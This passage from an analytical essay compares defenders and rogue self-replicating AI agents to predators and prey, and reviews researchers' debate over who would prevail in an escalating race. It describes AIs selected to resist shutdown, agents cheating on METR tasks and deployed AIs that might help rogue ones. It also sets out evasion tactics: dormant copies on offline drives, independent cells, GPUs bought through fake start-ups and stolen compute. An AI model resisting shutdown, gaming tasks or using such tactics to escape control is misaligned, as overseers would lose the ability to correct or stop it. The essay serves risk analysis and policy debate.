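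In nature, populations change in size while they evolve. *Disentangling eco-evolutionary dynamics of predator-prey coevolution* (van Velzen and Gaedke, 2017) models both kinds of change together. The outcome depended on how quickly each side adapted and how large the drawbacks of its adaptations were. When attack and defence both had very large drawbacks, predators and prey settled at steady numbers. When the drawbacks of attack were much larger than those of defence, the predators died out because they could not catch enough to live on. Between these extremes, numbers and traits often rose and fell in cycles.

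Similar endings seem possible for a race with rogue agents, but defenders would have to measure more than *p* to tell them apart.

| Ending | Success rate of takedowns | Number of copies | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standoff | Steady | Steady | Steady on both sides |
| Extinction of the lineage | Could be high or low | Falls to zero | Defenders can do less |
| Cycles | Rises and falls | Rises and falls | Rises and falls |
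| One side gives up | Stops being informative if attempts stop | Grows if defenders give up | Falls on one side |
| Rising cost to both | Steady | Could be steady | Rises on both sides |

Only the rogue AI lineage can go extinct. Defenders would find it hard to know if it had, because they can't detect a copy stored on a disconnected drive until somebody starts it.

Besides the agents' disguises, the defenders' budgets could cause cycles if defenders cut spending whenever rogue copies became rare. Predator numbers also fall after predators eat most of their prey, but they fall because the predators starve. Defenders could break the cycle by continuing to search after copies became rare.

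One side can give up without having lost. Conficker's creators may have stopped because they had made enough money or because the worm was attracting too much attention. Defenders might reasonably tolerate a small lineage that did little harm, as people tolerate some spam. Tolerating it would be riskier if its agents could learn while nobody was hunting them.

A race with rising costs might be the hardest to recognise as a problem, because the usual measures would look normal. In the Tullock contest, the odds stay the same if both sides double their effort. Defenders would then spend twice as much for the same rate of successful takedowns, but if only they returned to their old budget, their chance of winning an even contest would fall from 50 percent to 33 percent.

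## Whom do researchers expect to gain from escalation?

Researchers disagree about who would gain if rogue AI agents and defenders kept escalating. Some expect natural selection to favour the rogues. Others expect defenders to stay ahead because they control most of the computing power, and others expect rogues to survive without ever winning. Most of these arguments would still work if the life-dinner principle were false, because they depend on how agents copy themselves, how they improve and what hardware they can use.

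### Why selection might favour rogue agents

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: agents will differ in their goals and abilities, new agents will resemble old ones because developers reuse code, training data and whole models, and people will copy some agents more than others. Hendrycks was writing mainly about agents that companies choose to use, but he expected competition between companies to favour agents that are hard to control.

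One of his examples compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one that has become part of a company's daily operations. Suppose companies start with 100 of each kind and every month switch off 20 percent of the easy ones and 5 percent of the others. After a year, about 7 of the easy ones and 54 of the others are still running, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining AIs are hard to switch off. This result doesn't require anyone to intend it or the AIs to want to survive, and it occurs even though both kinds had the same amount to lose.

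Hendrycks expected this to happen quickly, because several generations of AI could pass in minutes. He thought AIs would probably evolve ways around people's best efforts to switch them off. But he did not expect AIs to benefit from arms races with one another. In nature, arms races waste resources and often leave species no better off than their ancestors, and he thought perpetual conflict would be as bad for AIs as for people.

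In 2024, some AI safety researchers applied this reasoning to agents that had already escaped. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to rent a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, and an agent can earn $2 an hour with it. The agent can then rent a second GPU for a second copy, and the two copies can rent two more. Growth would stop eventually, but by then the agent might persist like a virus, lying dormant on a few private computers and spreading again later. The researchers worried that nobody would be able to remove all such agents, and that each attempt would leave behind the ones that were best at surviving. They did not necessarily expect the first ones to be deadly.

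Critics objected that evolution is slow compared with deliberate design. Supporters of the argument agreed, but said that much of the improvement would come from people. Open-source developers keep finding ways to shrink models and run them across several machines, and a rogue agent could use their work. This makes the argument more plausible, but also makes it depend less on selection.

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They warned that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help AIs escape that control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological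 Research. An AI could be dangerous without being cleverer than people, since even the rabies virus can manipulate mammals. Evolving AIs could also pass on what they had learned and redesign themselves, rather than relying on chance mutations.

The claim that control selects "most strongly" for escape is too general, because takedowns exert little selection pressure if most copies stop running for other reasons, such as unpaid bills. The claim applies best to a lineage that defenders hunt hard but cannot eliminate.

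In their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call for regulation to avoid a "harmful coevolutionary arms race" altogether.

### Why defenders might stay ahead

The main reply to the 2024 argument was that an escaped agent would have to operate on the fringes of society and constantly fight off attempts to find it and shut it down. To remain a serious threat, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less computing power. A small group of copies might escape notice, but a group that spent millions of dollars on computing would be like a large criminal organisation, and the police would have many ways to detect it.

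On this view, AI that people deploy on purpose is a greater danger than rogue AI. While rogue copies struggled to survive, companies would be running millions of other copies on sensitive work such as AI research, and some of those might have harmful goals. A model that already had access to a company's systems would not need to break in. Researchers originally tested whether models could replicate mainly because it was a convenient measure of how dangerous they might be, rather than because they saw escaped copies as the main threat.

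A rogue agent might keep up by stealing a company's latest model or downloading a new open-weight one, but it would still need hardware to run the model. A model with 5 terabytes of weights would need at least eight servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each. At $1 per GPU per hour, those 64 GPUs would cost about $560,000 a year. A much smaller model could run on a home computer, but it would probably be less capable than the defenders' models.

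The rogue might also struggle to earn that money honestly. If many companies sold similar AI services, competition would push prices down towards the cost of computing and leave little profit for an agent that paid for its hardware. An agent that stole its computing power would avoid this problem and gain the kind of cost advantage that lets the side with the smaller prize win a Tullock contest.

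The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich doubt that competition between companies would produce selfish AI. *The Selfish Machine?* points out that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds have become gentle and obedient because breeders often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. AI developers decide which models to train, release and retire, so they can select against models that deceive people or seek power. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill.

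This argument offers little reassurance about AI that has already escaped. An AI that copied itself without human supervision would be like a domestic animal that had gone feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that highly intelligent AIs competing in this way could be very dangerous.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that the comparison with domestic animals was too reassuring even for AI that had not escaped. Breeders usually select for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect whether people can control the animal, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might affect whether people can control the AI. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster but have not become harder to control. This is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program can only choose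 moves, while an agent that can write code and send emails has many more ways to use its intelligence against the people controlling it.

Testing might not reveal the problem either. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that developers can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 runs. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no such failure, but customers who run it a million times should expect about ten.

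In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry answered that breeders also judged animals by their outward traits for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. But a breeder who misjudged a puppy ended up with one dangerous dog, at least at first, whereas a developer could release thousands of copies of a misjudged model on the same day.

### Surviving without winning

Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral one day, by accident or by deliberate release. He expects them to be very hard to eradicate, and notes that people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, the apprentice splits an enchanted broom with an axe and both halves keep working. Boudry adds that with natural selection, each blow would also favour the brooms that were hardest to destroy.

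Even so, he expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently. His closest comparison is with computer viruses. A new virus may have an early advantage, but defenders update their software long before it has infected every computer, and decades of such attacks have not led to a truly catastrophic outcome. He also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey.

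These comparisons are less reassuring than they seem. Computer viruses such as Conficker have mostly relied on people to improve them, so defenders have had human opponents who could lose interest or go to prison. Parasites that killed all their hosts may have died out with them, leaving biologists mostly the less destructive ones to study. A parasite can also do terrible harm to a species without wiping it out. The comparisons make a complete victory for rogue AI seem less likely, but they can't be used to estimate how much damage it could do in a long stalemate.

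In the 2024 debate, some researchers compared rogue agents with insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have often survived even when governments devoted enormous resources to eliminating them. A rogue AI could divide itself into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own security and source of money. The cells could buy GPUs through fake start-ups or hire people to buy them in shops. Defenders who found one cell might learn little about where the others were. The cells could still share a weakness if they all ran the same model.

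The people who made this comparison did not think rogue agents would obtain even 5 percent of the world's GPUs. They expected the agents' position to worsen over time, as manufacturers and governments became more careful about who received new chips. They claimed only that agents about as capable as people might be difficult to eliminate completely, even if the whole world tried. Such agents could survive without ever rivaling the leading AI companies, just as an insurgent group can survive for decades without coming close to overthrowing a government.

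Dividing into cells would also have a drawback. If every cell ran the 5-terabyte model, 100 cells would need 6,400 GPUs, so the lineage might have to choose between a few capable cells, which would be easier to eliminate, and many weaker ones.

A small surviving population of rogue agents could still matter if governments wanted to slow AI development, because companies might stop training new models while the rogue agents continued to improve. Sceptics replied that a world able to pause AI development could also cut off most of the rogues' computing power. That may be too optimistic, because an AI company has employees and offices that inspectors can visit, and a rogue agent may have neither.

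### Where the arguments part

Both sides of the 2024 debate could agree that people would hunt rogue agents but disagree about whether the hunters would destroy a lineage before it found a better way to hide.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies of a rogue AI, and each starts an average of 0.5 new copies before defenders delete it. Unless something changes, the lineage will die out after producing about 1,000 more copies. If one new copy in 10,000 has a change that lets it evade the defenders and multiply, the lineage has about a 10 percent chance of producing such a copy before it dies out. If weaker defenses let each copy start an average of 0.9 new ones, the lineage will produce about 9,000 more copies, and the chance rises to about 60 percent. Control can therefore succeed without being perfect, and in this example stronger control makes resistance less likely to appear, although Müller and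 his colleagues are right that imperfect control can backfire.

The lineage's odds of survival depend heavily on where improvements come from. If one new copy in 100 had the change, the lineage would almost certainly survive even the more effective hunt. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves with no source of variation. They also object that Hendrycks does not make clear whether useful changes in AI would come from copying errors or from deliberate design.

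Boudry thinks an AI would need thousands of generations or more to evolve a desire to survive. That would give defenders plenty of time if this desire were their only worry. But Anthropic's experiment showed that an agent can get better at a task much sooner by reading notes from earlier copies. Boudry and Friederich accept that intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution, but they see no reason to expect planned evolution to favour selfishness the way blind selection does.

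The researchers also disagree about whether to act before serious harm occurs. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle overlooks the harm of doing without a technology. He blames the principle's use against nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He still supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

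So the dispute is largely about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues cite Palisade's experiments as evidence that it is close, although the agents in those experiments were following instructions to copy themselves.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable way to decide when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to require special controls. Without one, regulators might wait for an obvious disaster. A rogue agent that paid its bills and harmed nobody might not provoke a serious response, which would give it time to spread or improve. The argument that police would notice a large rogue operation is therefore weaker for a small, quiet one.

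Defenders' advantage in computing power also depends on whether they can trust the AI they run. Boudry says that people will need "docile and fully domesticated AIs to hunt down the feral ones". But the sceptics of 2024 thought rogue agents were the smaller danger because AI that people had deployed might be untrustworthy. If they were right, some of the AIs guarding computer networks could help rogue agents, turning some of the defenders' computing power against them.

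### Which arguments need high stakes?

The life-dinner principle is a claim about evolution, and none of the main arguments needs it.

| Argument | Side it favours | What it depends on | Survives without the life-dinner principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal favours the agents that are hardest to remove | Rogue | Inherited differences and repeated removals | Yes |
| Rogue agents fall behind AI companies' models | Defenders | Who controls most computing power | Yes |
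| Developers can breed AI to be obedient | Defenders | Who controls reproduction | Yes, but it doesn't cover AI that has escaped |
| Rogue agents can survive as insurgents do | Neither | Separate cells and places to hide | Yes |
| Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid deletion | Rogue | What the AI expects to lose | Yes, because it is about choices rather than evolution |

The argument in the last row relies most directly on what an AI has to lose. Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of it: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Selection, by contrast, could favour AIs that are hard to switch off even if they have nothing to lose.

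Boudry considers Russell's argument weak and speculative. In his view, today's AIs want only what people have programmed into them, and will wait forever if nobody gives them instructions. But an agent halfway through a task already has instructions. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers train models to solve problems by whatever means they can find, which could give the models a motive to take more computing power. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Cheating on a test differs from trying to survive, but it suggests that an agent can break rules to reach a goal without an evolved desire to survive.

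Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that people should act now because the worst outcomes might include the collapse of human society. They present these stakes as a reason to try harder, not as a prediction about who would win. The life-dinner principle gives no reason to expect humanity as a whole to stay ahead just because its survival is at stake. Rabbits became faster because foxes killed some of them and others lived to breed, but a society that collapses has no descendants to inherit a better defence.
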